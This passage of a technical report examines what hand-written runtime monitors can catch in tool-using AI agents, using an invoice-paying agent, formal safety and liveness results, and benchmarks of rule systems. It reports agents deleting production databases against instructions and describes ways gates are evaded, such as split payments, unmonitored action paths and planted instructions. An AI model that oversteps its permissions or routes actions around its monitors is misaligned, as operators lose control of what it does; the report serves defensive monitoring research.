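# What fixed rule-based monitors can and cannot detect in deployed AI agents

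## What a fixed rule-based monitor is

A fixed rule-based monitor is a hand-written program that checks an AI agent's actions as the agent works. An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to run commands, edit files, send email or move money, repeatedly choosing an action, taking it and reading the result. A monitor might refuse every payment above a set sum, or raise an alarm whenever a command deletes a database. Its rules and thresholds stay the same throughout deployment. It checks only what passes between the model and its tools, not the numbers the model computes while producing text.

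Programmers have put checks like these around ordinary software for decades. The job is harder with an agent because nobody writes out its steps in advance. In this report, a failure is any outcome or action that breaks the task's requirements or the operator's policy, whether by error or intent. It is hard to say which failures a short list of conditions can catch.

### The agent loop and where a monitor stands

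*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software first assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model then produces either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, which names a tool and supplies its arguments. If the model requests a call, the software carries it out, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final message, and a single user request can lead to hundreds of calls. A run is one execution of this process, from the user's request to the final message.

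The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, acts on that text, for example by editing a file or transferring money from a bank account. The harness is the natural place for a monitor because a check there can delay or stop a request before it is carried out. A monitor that can block an action before it takes effect is called a gate. Other monitors read the record of actions afterwards.

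How much a gate can do depends heavily on the form of the requests it receives. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) points out that a general command-line tool gives the harness "only a command string", with the same shape for every action, whereas a dedicated tool supplies typed arguments that code can inspect. A payment is therefore easier to check when the request gives the supplier and amount as arguments than when it comes at the end of a line of shell script.

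An incident from April 2026 shows the difference between a gate and an instruction. Jer Crane, the founder of the car-rental software company PocketOS, was using a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task. *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (Baba Aissa, 2026), published by the French outlet Numerama, reports that three months of customer data disappeared in nine seconds. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the outage lasted 30 hours and that the company recovered its data two days later. By Crane's account, the agent had been instructed not to take destructive or irreversible actions without explicit permission. Asked afterwards to explain, it listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had deleted the storage volume to "fix" a credential mismatch.

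A rule that the agent can break in this way is an instruction, a piece of text that the model may or may not follow. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier case in which an assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. A model can do this without malice. Anthropic attributes the agent incidents in its internal log, which include attempted migrations on a production database, to models taking initiative that the user did not intend. An instruction changes how likely a model is to propose a deletion, while a gate determines what happens after the model proposes it, provided that the request passes through the gate in a form that its rules match.

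### The monitor as a function

Write *h*ₜ for everything the monitor has received up to step *t* of a run: actions, their arguments, tool results, timings, and any records the operator lets it read. This is the monitor's observation. The monitor is then a function *m* that takes the observation so far and returns one of three verdicts:

*m*(*h*ₜ) ∈ {allow, block, alarm}

"Alarm" lets the action through and notifies someone. Blocking an action also counts as raising an alarm. For a gate, *h*ₜ ends with the action the agent has just proposed, because that action has no result yet. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) defines a gate in nearly the same way, as a function that takes the history of past effects, the proposed action and the scores of any fallible judges, and decides whether to allow, block or substitute the action. A fixed rule-based monitor is the case with no judge scores.

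"Fixed" means that *m* does not change during deployment, which excludes thresholds that drift with recent traffic and rules that a system rewrites after an incident. A fixed monitor can still have memory, such as a log that grows with every action. The same request may then get different verdicts on Monday and Tuesday, even though the function that reads the log has not changed.

"Hand-written" excludes functions learned from examples and rules written by a model. *guardscope* (2026) describes two systems that use model-written rules: GuardAgent, which turns a safety request into guardrail code, and ShieldAgent, which extracts checkable rules from policy documents. The resulting checks may run as predictably as any other code, but the model that writes them can mistranslate the policy.

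"Without internal state" means that the monitor does not read the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act. This reasoning is text, separate from the activations, so a rule could search it for particular words if the harness passed it to the monitor.

### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company has an agent that opens supplier invoices from a mailbox and pays them through a payment tool with three arguments: supplier, invoice number and amount. The company puts a gate in front of the tool, with three rules. No payment may exceed 5,000. The supplier must be on an approved list. The invoice number must not already be in the gate's own log. The whole program fits in a few lines:

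```
for a proposed payment (supplier, invoice, amount):
    if amount > 5000:               block
    if supplier not in approved:    block
    if invoice in log:              block
    otherwise: add invoice to log, allow
```

The agent opens invoice 2041 from Harlow Paper, for 1,840, and requests payment. The gate compares 1,840 with 5,000, finds Harlow Paper on the approved list, and finds no entry for 2041 in its log. It logs 2041 and returns "allow". The harness then calls the bank and appends the bank's confirmation to the agent's prompt.

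The agent later finds a reminder from Harlow Paper, sent before the money arrived, with the same invoice attached. It mistakes the invoice for a new bill and requests the payment again. The amount and the supplier pass as before, but invoice 2041 is now in the log, so the gate returns "block" and the payment is not made. The agent receives a refusal from the harness instead of a confirmation and continues its loop. It might report the duplicate to the accounts department or move on to the next message.

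The approved list is part of the observation, not the rules. When the accounts department adds a supplier, it changes a record that the gate reads, but the condition "supplier not in approved" stays the same. Only the gate writes to the log, so if the agent wrongly concludes that it has never paid invoice 2041, the third check is unaffected.

### Detecting, preventing and getting it wrong

A monitor can detect a failure without preventing it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, distinguishes systems that observe and report a violation from systems that observe and intervene, and notes that the studies commonly call both "runtime monitoring". In the invoice example, a monitor that reads the bank statement each evening could detect a double payment, but the company would then have to ask for its money back.

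A monitor that runs after an action can use both the request and the result, while a gate must decide from the request alone. For payments and deletions, operators tend to use a gate anyway, because a correct alarm about an irreversible action may come too late to help. Correctly blocking an action still doesn't complete the task.

Either kind of monitor can err in two ways. A miss is a failure on which the monitor raises no alarm. Suppose the agent misreads 1,840 as 4,180. The supplier is on the list, the invoice number is new, and the amount is under the cap, so no rule is triggered and the wrong sum goes out. Mistakes like this are common. When Rabanser and colleagues examined agents in a simulated customer-service benchmark, wrong charges and refunds were the most frequent policy violation across all the models. A false alarm is an alarm on correct work. If a second supplier also numbers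 an invoice 2041, the third rule blocks a payment that the company owes.

The two error rates are conditional probabilities, with different denominators:

false-alarm rate = P(alarm | correct work)
miss rate = P(no alarm | failure)

When failures are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can waste a great deal of reviewers' attention. Suppose a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 0.5% and a miss rate of 25% checks 10,000 payments, 20 of which are failures. It catches 15 failures, misses 5, and raises about 50 false alarms, so roughly three in four alarms are false. Someone has to review each alarm. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) compares such reviewers to cybersecurity analysts, who face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss the ones that matter.

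Moving a threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A cap of 1,000 would have stopped the mistaken payment of 4,180, but also a large share of the company's ordinary bills. Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result from statistics, to show that for a given miss rate and a given set of information, no rule or combination of rules can push the false-alarm rate below a certain minimum. Richer information can lower that minimum, but does not always. The result assumes that the gate's verdicts do not affect what the agent proposes next, which stops being true once a blocked agent tries something else.

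### Rules, trained classifiers and model judges

One alternative to hand-written rules is a trained classifier, usually a small model that has learned from labelled examples to sort text into acceptable and unacceptable. Llama Guard, which screens the inputs and outputs of language models, is a well-known example. *AgentTrust* (2026) identifies a weakness in how such general-purpose moderators judge actions: their verdict on a command that erases an entire file system depends on the surrounding text, although the relevant fact is that the command cannot be undone.

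A model judge is a general language model that assesses a proposed action, sometimes against a policy written in plain words. The line between a classifier and a model judge is not sharp. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a mode of its coding agent in which every tool call passes through a classifier that is a second instance of Claude. The blog gu-log (2026) reports that in Anthropic's measurements, the classifier's first stage alone raised false alarms on 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls and missed 6.6% of 52 overeager actions by real agents. The full pipeline cut false alarms to 0.4%, but misses rose to 17%. The 17% figure is rough because it is based on only 52 cases, but the change fits the usual tradeoff between false alarms and misses.

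A judge can take on questions that code cannot. Ray's example is an assistant that handles email and payments. Code can add up the day's transfers to one recipient and check whether they exceed a cap, but checking whether an email contains personal data requires reading the text, and whatever reads it will sometimes be wrong. In the invoice case, a judge could consider whether the bill describes anything the company would plausibly have ordered.

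Operators still choose rules, and the most obvious reason is that rules take little time and computation to run. Dantas and colleagues report an overhead of milliseconds per rule for AgentSpec, a language for writing runtime rules, though it was the only one of the six enforcement systems they compared that published such a figure. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) gives a median delay of 53 milliseconds for the Open Agent Passport, which intercepts each tool call, checks it against declared policies and produces a signed audit record. This reason is weaker than it was, however. Srikumar and Nguyen note that Anthropic cut the computing overhead of its classifiers for model outputs from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a heavier analysis only on the small share that the light check flags.

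Repeatability has held up better as a reason. Given the same observation, a rule returns the same verdict every time, so an auditor can replay a disputed payment and find the line of code that stopped it. Language models do not behave like this. Rabanser and colleagues ran agents built on 15 models five times on each task, with random sampling turned off wherever the model allowed it, and agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it consistently. They tested agents, not judges, but a judge is also a language model, so its verdicts very likely vary in the same way.

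Persuasive text does not change the result of a fixed rule. An invoice for 7,300 can include a paragraph explaining that the finance director has already approved an exception to the 5,000 limit. A model acting as judge may give the paragraph some weight, but the comparison of 7,300 with 5,000 comes out the same whatever the paragraph contains. Rules can still be evaded, since someone who knows the cap can send two bills for 3,650, but evasion requires a request that satisfies the conditions as written, not just an argument. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a 2026 paper on agents that improve themselves, builds this difference into its design. A model advises on what mechanical checks cannot catch, but it cannot approve anything they have rejected.

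Rules are narrow, however. Rabanser and colleagues write that rule-based monitors offer "formal guarantees but limited coverage of novel failure modes", while monitors built from models share the unreliability of the agents they supervise. They raise this as a problem for future research and did not measure it, but the invoice gate fits their description of rules. As long as every payment request passes through the gate and the code is correct, no single payment above 5,000 will go out, whichever model runs the agent and whatever text the agent has read. The gate guarantees nothing about the mistaken payment of 4,180, which is below the limit. Srikumar and Nguyen defend monitoring by arguing that constraints such as sandboxes only work for failures one can predict. A fixed rule has the same limitation, since someone has to think of duplicate invoices before writing the line that blocks them.

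## What rules can express about a single run

The invoice gate applies its 5,000 limit to each payment separately. Suppose the agent finds five invoices from Harlow Paper for 4,800 each and pays them one after another. Perhaps a fraudster who knows the limit has split a false bill for 24,000 into five. The gate allows all five payments because each is under 5,000, the supplier is on the approved list and none of the invoice numbers is in the log.

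Lowering the cap would only change the number of pieces. What helps is a rule that adds the payments up:

```
for a proposed payment (supplier, invoice, amount):
    if total[supplier] + amount > 10000:   block
    otherwise: add amount to total[supplier], allow
```

With a limit of 10,000 per supplier, the first two payments bring the total to 9,600. A third would bring it to 14,400, so the gate blocks that payment, and the company loses 9,600 instead of 24,000. If Harlow Paper really has sent three bills of 4,800, the block is a false alarm. If the total resets with each run, anyone can get around the limit by spreading the bills over several runs.

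### Memory, order and time

The running total differs from the cap only because the monitor keeps a number from one action to the next. Stored state also lets a rule constrain the order of actions. Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) gives the example of a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs one bit of memory, which starts at 0 and changes to 1 when the program first reads a file. From then on, the monitor refuses every attempt to send. Schneider calls such a machine a security automaton. It has a set of states, one or more starting states, and a function that gives the next state for each state and action. If the function gives no next state for an action, the monitor halts the program.

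An accounts department could write many useful rules in this form. For example, the agent may not pay an invoice before looking up the purchase order, or pay a supplier whose bank details it changed earlier in the same run. If the gate records the time of each payment, it can also enforce a limit such as three payments in ten minutes. Some rules need a memory that grows without limit, but Schneider expects the policies people care about to need only a modest amount.

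In practice, the difficulty is more often in defining a rule's terms. The rule against sending covers only the actions its author has counted as sending. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some buried deep in the system, and that the rule's author has to find them all.

### Violations that show in finite time

When an agent breaks any of the rules above, the violation becomes certain at a specific step, and nothing the agent does later can undo it. For example, once three payments of 4,800 have gone out, the agent has sent 14,400 to one supplier. Computer scientists call this kind of requirement a safety property, and they call the part of the run up to and including that step a bad prefix.

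Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), give the exact definition. Write σ for a run, which may be finite or infinite, and *P*(σ) for "σ meets the requirement". Then *P* is a safety property if, for every σ,

¬*P*(σ) ⇒ there is a finite prefix σ′ of σ such that ¬*P*(τ) for every run τ that begins with σ′

"Safety" is a technical term here and doesn't depend on how much harm a violation does. A rule that every email must be under 200 words is a safety property, while a requirement that a medical agent eventually warn the patient is not, even though breaking that requirement could do far more harm.

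Schneider proved that a monitor limited to observing a program's steps and halting it can enforce only safety properties. Such a monitor receives only the current run, so it cannot enforce requirements that compare several runs. It also has no information about the future, and the run might stop at any moment, so it has to reject a sequence of actions that breaks the requirement now, even if a later action would have fixed the violation. Finally, if it rejects a run, it has to do so after a finite number of steps. A requirement that fits all three conditions is a safety property.

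The result is also why operators can write rules one at a time. Several halting monitors running side by side enforce all of their policies, so adding the running total to the gate does not weaken the guarantee of the 5,000 cap. An operator can also replace a requirement that no monitor can enforce with a stricter one that a monitor can, but this causes false alarms on runs that break the stricter rule and not the original requirement. Schneider notes the extreme case, in which a policy that forbids every execution satisfies any such requirement but is useless.

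### "The agent eventually pays the invoice"

Suppose the company wants more than a limit on wrong payments. It also wants the agent to pay each genuine invoice eventually. Ten steps into a run, the agent has not paid invoice 2041. That is no violation, since it might pay at step eleven. The same is true after a thousand steps, or a million. Any finite run without the payment can be continued into one that contains it, so the requirement has no bad prefix, and no monitor can ever correctly report that the agent has broken it. Requirements that any finite run can still go on to satisfy are called liveness properties:

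for every finite run σ there is a run τ that begins with σ and has *P*(τ)

Schneider gives a commercial example of the same limit. Once a seller has taken a customer's money, a monitor can block every action except delivering the service, but it cannot guarantee delivery, because the seller can stop acting altogether. Similarly, a gate could refuse every other tool call until the agent pays invoice 2041, but it could not make the agent pay.

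Adding a deadline makes violations of the requirement detectable. If the agent must pay by 30 June and the log contains no payment when that day ends, the violation is certain and a monitor with a clock can raise an alarm. But Schneider points out that halting a program does not stop time. A deadline measured in seconds is therefore a safety property that a monitor cannot enforce by halting the agent. The monitor can enforce a deadline measured in steps, though this doesn't ensure payment. If the rule forbids reaching step 50 with the invoice unpaid, the monitor can prevent a violation by stopping the agent at step 49, but Harlow Paper still won't have been paid.

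*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) also counts a run as a violation if it stops before meeting its obligation. Under that definition, even a deadline measured in steps is not purely a safety property, because a run that stopped early could have become acceptable had it continued.

Unlike the servers and operating systems that this theory is often applied to, an agent normally ends its run with a final message to the user. An operator can therefore require the agent to have paid or reported every invoice it opened before it sends that message. If invoice 2041 has been neither paid nor reported, the final message completes a bad prefix, and the harness can hold the message back. This still doesn't get the invoice paid, but it stops the agent from closing the job as if it had finished.

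### Monitors that hold back or add actions

Schneider's theorem covers monitors that can only halt the program. Ligatti and his co-authors studied monitors that can also suppress an action, insert one of their own, or do both. They call a monitor with both powers an edit automaton.

Whether the power to suppress and insert actions helps a monitor depends on whether the monitor may delay actions. In their 2003 report, Ligatti and colleagues first require the monitor to pass on each action of an acceptable run before it considers the next one. Under this requirement, if a program may attempt any action in any order, all the monitors they study enforce exactly the safety properties, so the extra powers add nothing. A language model can request any of its tools at any time, so this case fits an agent well.

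A monitor that can delay actions can enforce more rules than one that can only halt the run. One such monitor, the edit automaton, can hold back every action until the sequence so far is acceptable and then release the whole batch. For runs that end, Ligatti and colleagues proved that this method enforces any property that a program can check. In their example, a market customer may take apples and pay in either order but must do both. A halting monitor would have to stop the customer at the first step, because either step alone breaks the rule, whereas an edit automaton holds the first step until the second arrives. The 2005 paper extends the analysis to runs that may go on forever, where edit automata can enforce every reasonable safety property and some but not all liveness properties.

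The method works only if the monitor can simulate an action without performing it. Ligatti and colleagues give email as a case where it cannot. The monitor has to send the message to get a reply, and it cannot unsend the message after seeing what the program does with that reply. This problem arises constantly with agents, because each tool's result affects what the model requests next. Reddy (2009), in *Program Monitoring in a Mandatory-results Model*, found that monitors that must return a result for every action can still enforce more than the safety properties, including some liveness properties.

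This is practical for some payments. Suppose the company requires a ledger entry for every payment, and the agent usually pays before writing the entry. The gate can queue the payment, return "queued" to the agent, and release the money once the ledger entry arrives. This works as long as the agent can write the entry without the bank's confirmation number. If it needs that number, the gate never releases the payment, because the agent can't write the entry until the payment goes through.

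### Rule languages for agents

Several research groups have built languages in which developers can write such rules without programming a gate from scratch. An AgentSpec rule has three parts: a trigger, a predicate and an enforcement. For the invoice cap, the trigger would be a call to the payment tool, the predicate would check whether the amount exceeds 5,000, and the enforcement would reject the call.

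*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Agent-C, which focuses on the order in which an agent makes calls. Its basic rules can require one call to come before another, one to come after another, or several to follow a particular sequence. In the paper's shop example, the agent may not retrieve an order's details until it has successfully looked up the customer by email. The rule also requires that this customer owns the order, which Agent-C checks by querying the shop's records. The sequence of calls matters because a customer-service agent can leak data while handling a request that looks ordinary. In one test, a customer asked to return a camera and gave the order number. An agent monitored by DynaGuard, a guard model that judges calls against a policy in plain English, fetched and disclosed the order without establishing who was asking.

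Agent-C's check implements the bad-prefix idea almost directly. It keeps a record of the run so far, adds the proposed call, and translates the record and the rules into a logical formula. An automated solver then looks for any continuation of the run that would satisfy the rules. If none exists, the call would complete a bad prefix, so Agent-C discards it and has the model generate another. For example, if the agent must close every file it opens, Agent-C still lets it open one, because the agent can close it later. When the agent tries to finish, Agent-C adds an end marker to the record and checks again. If a file is still open, the run ends with an error status. Kamath and colleagues proved that every run that ends without this status satisfies the rules.

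They tested the system on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks with 115 from a shop and 50 from an airline. Conformance is the share of tasks in which the agent kept to the policy, and utility is the share in which it also completed the task. With Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, as the agent, Kamath and colleagues report:

| Guardrail | Shop: conformance | Shop: utility | Airline: conformance | Airline: utility |
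|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |

The 100% is roughly what one would expect from the proof, because Agent-C lets through no call that breaks the rules as encoded. The utility scores are more informative because no theorem guarantees them. Agent-C's utility was much higher than AgentSpec's on the shop tasks and slightly lower on the airline tasks. The AgentSpec scores warrant some caution, because the developers of a competing system wrote the AgentSpec rules. A team with more experience in AgentSpec's language might have better encoded the airline's cancellation policy, which AgentSpec failed to enforce in this test.

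Stronger models broke policy less often in ordinary tasks, so the rules had less to prevent. Without a guardrail, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept to the shop's policy in 93% of tasks and to the airline's in 70%. But when Kamath and colleagues wrote 17 shop tasks in which the customer pushes for something forbidden, the same model carried out the harmful request in five of them (29%). Agent-C reduced this to zero.

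Agent-C gets a replacement call in different ways depending on the model. With open-weight models, it steers generation piece by piece, which is more than an external gate would do. With commercial models, it can only reject a whole call and prompt again. For a smaller Qwen model on the shop tasks, switching from steering to reprompting lowered utility from 42.1% to 36.5% but left conformance at 100%. The guarantee therefore comes from checking the call, which a gate outside the model can do just as well.

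### The argument from undecidability

Some critics hold that rules like these must fail because of Rice's theorem, from 1953. Under this theorem, no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. *The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) applies the theorem to AI agents. "This program's effects comply with the policy" is such a property, and McCann concludes that no runtime monitor can determine in general whether an arbitrary program's next action will violate a policy.

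Rice's theorem does not limit the invoice gate, because the theorem concerns everything a program might do on every possible input. The gate checks a single finished request, for 4,800 to Harlow Paper, when the stored total is 9,600. It adds the two numbers and compares the sum with 10,000, which always finishes quickly. It does not need to predict the agent's next action, because it runs only after the agent proposes that action.

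McCann accepts this later in the same paper. He writes that if a program submits each intended effect as structured data, a gate can decide whether the request has the required permission, because the gate examines the request, not the program behind it. He recommends this design. A harness that carries out typed tool calls already works in much the same way, so his argument supports checking an agent's requests rather than predicting its behaviour.

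The theorem does matter when the request itself contains a program. If the agent asks to run a 300-line script, a gate may need to know whether the script would ever delete the customer database, and no checker can answer that correctly for all scripts. The gate can refuse every script it cannot clear, but it will then refuse some harmless ones. This undecidability is a reason to check actions as they happen. The operator can move the check to the database, where the script's commands arrive one at a time and a rule can judge each of them. Ligatti and colleagues cite a formal comparison by Hamlen, Schneider and Morrisett, which found that monitors with access to a program's text can enforce strictly more properties than analysis of the text before the program runs.

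The theorem applies to every algorithm, including a language model running on a computer, so it limits model judges as well as rules. If a judge recognises dangerous scripts better than a rule does, this is because its approximation is more accurate on the scripts that people actually write.

### When harmful and harmless actions look alike

A more serious objection depends on another sense of "semantic". *AgentTrust* distinguishes dangerous actions that have a fixed signature, such as a command that erases a whole file system, from those that are dangerous because of their destination, content or purpose. A rule can match the first kind. For the second, consider an engineer who retrieves a stored password to fix a fault and a thief who retrieves it with the same command. The paper argues that rules cannot, "by construction", separate such pairs, because any pattern that matches the theft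 also matches the repair.

To test this, the paper added hand-written rules for cloud services, Kubernetes (software that manages groups of servers) and the pipelines that build and release code to an existing set. The new rules were written using development data and scored on a separate collection of realistic actions, in which most of the dangerous actions were semantic. Overall accuracy rose from 48% to 56%, but it stayed at 29% for databases, 59% for observability tools and 50% for software supply chains, three categories that the paper treats as semantic. Another rule set, tuned as closely as possible to the available data, reached 47.6%. Four model judges scored between 83.6% and 85.2%.

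This is good evidence that adding rules can bring little improvement, but weaker evidence for an absolute barrier. A pack of rules aimed at cloud services and release pipelines might well leave the database score unchanged because few of its rules concern databases. Some of the paper's pairs also differ in ways a rule could check. In one, a read-only database query begins with SELECT, while a command that copies a table to an outside destination begins with COPY. Another contrasts sending routine usage data with sending stolen data to an attacker. A list of approved addresses can distinguish these two, unless the attacker abuses an approved address.

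The judges' success counts against the stronger claim. If two actions were identical in everything the monitor received, a judge would have no better basis than a rule for telling them apart. Assuming the judges read no more than the rules did, their scores of around 84% mean that most of the relevant differences were in the text, but nobody had managed to write them down as conditions. This limit on hand-written rules will probably last, but it comes from how hard the differences are to describe. In the password case, by contrast, if the command and its whole history are the same for the engineer and the thief, the monitor lacks the information to tell them apart, and a better rule language will not supply it.

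### From written policy to working rules

Most organisations already have their policies in prose, and a language model can turn that prose into rules, but the evidence on how well models do this is mixed. When Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write Agent-C rules from the shop's policy, the generated rules matched the hand-written ones on conformance and utility. But Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which only 25% to 34% of models' translations into a formal planning language kept the intended meaning.

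*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a system that has a model extract candidate rules from a policy document, checks them mechanically, and enforces those that pass with a gate that makes no model calls. Some of the candidates were faulty. One clause in the policy required the agent to authenticate the user before any action. The model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could start. Another candidate required the user's confirmation for eight tools that only read data, so the agent would have had to ask permission to check a flight's status. Others referred to arguments that the tool does not have.

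Defects like these were common. The mechanical check repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules for an airline and 13% of those for a shop. Only 10 of 79 airline candidates and 5 of 53 shop candidates survived, a larger loss than the reported defects account for. A more powerful model still produced six candidates, out of 91, that referred to missing arguments. Comparing each rule with the list of tools and their arguments was enough to find such faults, without any advanced logic.

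A rule can also be well formed and still wrong. Yu and colleagues looked for such rules by checking the rules against recorded runs of an agent that had no gate. On their development data, one rule would have refused 95.9% of the calls it governed in runs where the agent had completed its task correctly. An operator with a hand-written gate and logs from earlier runs could do the same test before deployment.

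On τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, the share of data-changing calls that broke the encoded parts of the policy fell with the checked rules from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. The airline agent also made a third as many data-changing calls, 116 instead of 353, yet it completed tasks more consistently over repeated attempts. The compiled rules did not perform significantly worse than 16 hand-written rules, but the sample was too small to show that the two sets are equally good.

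The same system shows how a rule can partly address a question of intent. In a simulated bank, attackers planted instructions in the documents that an agent reads, to redirect its payments. A rule cannot determine whether the user wants a particular payment, but it can check whether the user named the recipient or has paid them before. Yu and colleagues compiled such a rule from the bank's policy. No payment reached an attacker's account in 288 attacked tasks, whereas 46.5% of attacks succeeded without the gate. But the rule also refused a legitimate bill because the payee's account number appeared only in the bill. The share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed fell from 79% to 71%. In eight of the 288 attacked tasks, the planted instructions led the agent to pay someone already in the account's history, which the policy allows.

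## What the monitor does not see

Better rules help only if an action reaches the monitor and something in the monitor's observation differs between correct work and failure. Either condition can fail even when the rules contain no mistakes.

### Actions that bypass the monitor

The invoice gate stands in front of one payment tool. If the agent has other ways to act, the gate neither blocks nor logs what happens through them. The team behind *guardscope* set out to measure how large this problem is. They listed 15 paths by which a model's decision can take effect, and eight placements for a monitor. The placements run from no monitor at all to one in the operating system's kernel, the core software that opens files and network connections for every other program. For each pair, the team worked out whether an action on that path would cross the monitor's position:

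| Placement | Paths always checked, of 15 | What the monitor can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway, simplest version | 1 | The full content of each request |
| Gateway with all tool servers behind it | 3 | The full content of each request |
| Harness's own permission checks | 5 | Tool name, arguments, session context |
| Kernel | 13 | File paths, network addresses, process history |

Monitors that cover more paths record less detail about each action. A kernel record might show that some process connected to the bank's server, but it would not contain the supplier or the amount, or identify the tool call responsible. It would also be mixed in with records from unrelated programs. Nobody could write the 5,000 limit as a rule on such records. A gateway receives all the information needed to apply the rule, but it covers far fewer paths.

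Five of the 15 paths bypass every monitor placed above the kernel. Putting a gateway in front of a harness that has its own checks therefore gives the operator more detail about some actions but covers none of the five. A monitor in the kernel covers four of them, and covers the fifth only in some deployments.

To test the analysis, the team replayed a fixed script of 15 actions through real agent software, with no model involved, so every run was the same. Before each run, they sent an action that the policy had to refuse, and continued only if the monitor refused and logged it. They then compared the monitor's log with a separate kernel sensor's records, which they treated as accurate. With both a gateway and harness checks in place, the monitors checked all seven tool calls in the script, but the other eight actions took effect unchecked in every run.

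ActPlane, the kernel-level product they tested, checked seven of the 15 actions, well short of what its position allows. It missed the other eight, including all seven tool calls, because a kernel monitor only receives the events its developers have chosen to intercept. On these counts, ActPlane and the harness checks together would have covered 14 of the 15 actions, though the team did not run that combination. ActPlane was the only kernel-level control in their survey of existing systems, most of which use placements with narrower coverage.

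The script exercised only four of the 15 paths, so the counts for the other 11 are based on reasoning about the designs. The researchers drew up the list of paths in discussion with two AI models and may have missed some. They also warn that "checked" means only that an action went through the point where the monitor runs. A monitor with a badly written policy can check every action and still allow the wrong ones.

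### Whether small gaps add up

Agents take so many actions that even a small gap may matter. McCann supposes that a monitor covers 99% of the ways an agent can act and that each action is independent of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* actions escapes is then

1 − 0.99ⁿ

which is 63% for 100 actions and 99.996% for 1,000. He concludes that 99% coverage is inadequate for agents.

The result depends heavily on whether unmonitored actions occur independently of one another. If a monitor covers 99% of the actions in 1,000 runs of 100 actions each, 1,000 actions go unmonitored. If these are scattered at random, about 634 runs contain at least one. If they make up the whole of ten runs, only 1% of runs have a gap. If they are the first step of every run, all the runs have one. Average coverage of 99% is therefore compatible with gaps in anywhere from 1% to 100% of runs.

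Unchecked actions are unlikely to be scattered at random, as they would be if each action had a 1% chance of escaping the monitor. Whether a monitor checks an action depends on the path the action takes, and agents use some paths repeatedly. An agent that can act only through the monitored payment tool stays covered however long it works, but if an agent's daily routine includes an unmonitored step, the monitor misses that step every day. An attacker who knows of a gap can use it on the first action.

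In *Safety Does Not Compose*, Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested a related assumption, that each additional task carries the same risk of a successful attack. If so, a defence that works 95% of the time on one task is more likely than not to fail at least once in 14 tasks. The researchers gave an agent chains of tasks containing simulated attacks, with a defence that reset at the start of each task. The attacks succeeded in 2.9% of five-task chains and 6.2% of ten-task chains. At a constant risk per task, the rate for twenty-task chains would have been about 12%, but it stayed at 6.2%.

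Wu and colleagues note that a constant risk does not describe a deterministic guardrail, which blocks the same attack on every retry. Likewise, if a fixed rule lets a request through once, it will let an identical request through every time in the same circumstances. Longer runs add risk mainly when they include new kinds of action.

The 63% also counts unchecked actions, most of which may be harmless. McCann's broader point still holds for agents that act in many different ways, but an operator who wants a forecast needs to know which paths the agent uses and which of those the monitor covers.

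### Requests that understate their effects

An action can pass the gate and still have an effect that the gate does not check. Suppose the 5,000 limit is in dollars, and the developer of the payment tool switches the tool's currency to pounds. An agent's request for 4,800 is the same as it was before the switch, so the gate compares it with the limit and allows it. The bank then sends 4,800 pounds, which is worth more than 5,000 dollars.

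Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, separate the effects an action requests from the effects it actually has. The gate checks that the requested effects fall within what the user has permitted. For this check to limit what happens in the world, two relations have to hold:

actual effects ⊆ requested effects ⊆ permitted effects

The gate enforces only the relation on the right. The relation on the left depends on the tool, and it fails in the currency example. Zhang and Zhang prove that an agent's effects stay within the limits its users have set, however the agent changes, if four conditions are met. Both relations must hold, every action must pass through the monitor, the agent must be unable to tamper with the monitor, and any authority the agent hands to other agents must stay within the same limits. They list a change that the monitor does not observe as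 one way to break the relation on the left.

This matters more for agents than for ordinary software because much around an agent can change during deployment. Its developers may add a tool or replace the model, and the agent may save an instruction from a web page to its memory. A fixed rule keeps checking the same arguments, but it cannot determine from them whether they still describe what the tool does, because that depends on the tool.

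### A limit on every monitor

A failure can produce the same record as correct work, even if every action reaches the monitor and every request describes its effect correctly. When this happens, any monitor's performance has an exact limit.

Write *F*(*o*) for the probability that the monitor receives observation *o* when the work is a failure, and *C*(*o*) for the probability that it receives *o* when the work is correct. For a monitor that decides whether to raise an alarm from *o* alone, let *A* be the set of observations that trigger an alarm. Its detection rate, which is one minus the miss rate, is the total of *F*(*o*) over *A*. Its false-alarm rate is the total of *C*(*o*) over the same set. Subtracting one from the other gives

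detection rate − false-alarm rate = sum over *o* in *A* of [*F*(*o*) − *C*(*o*)]

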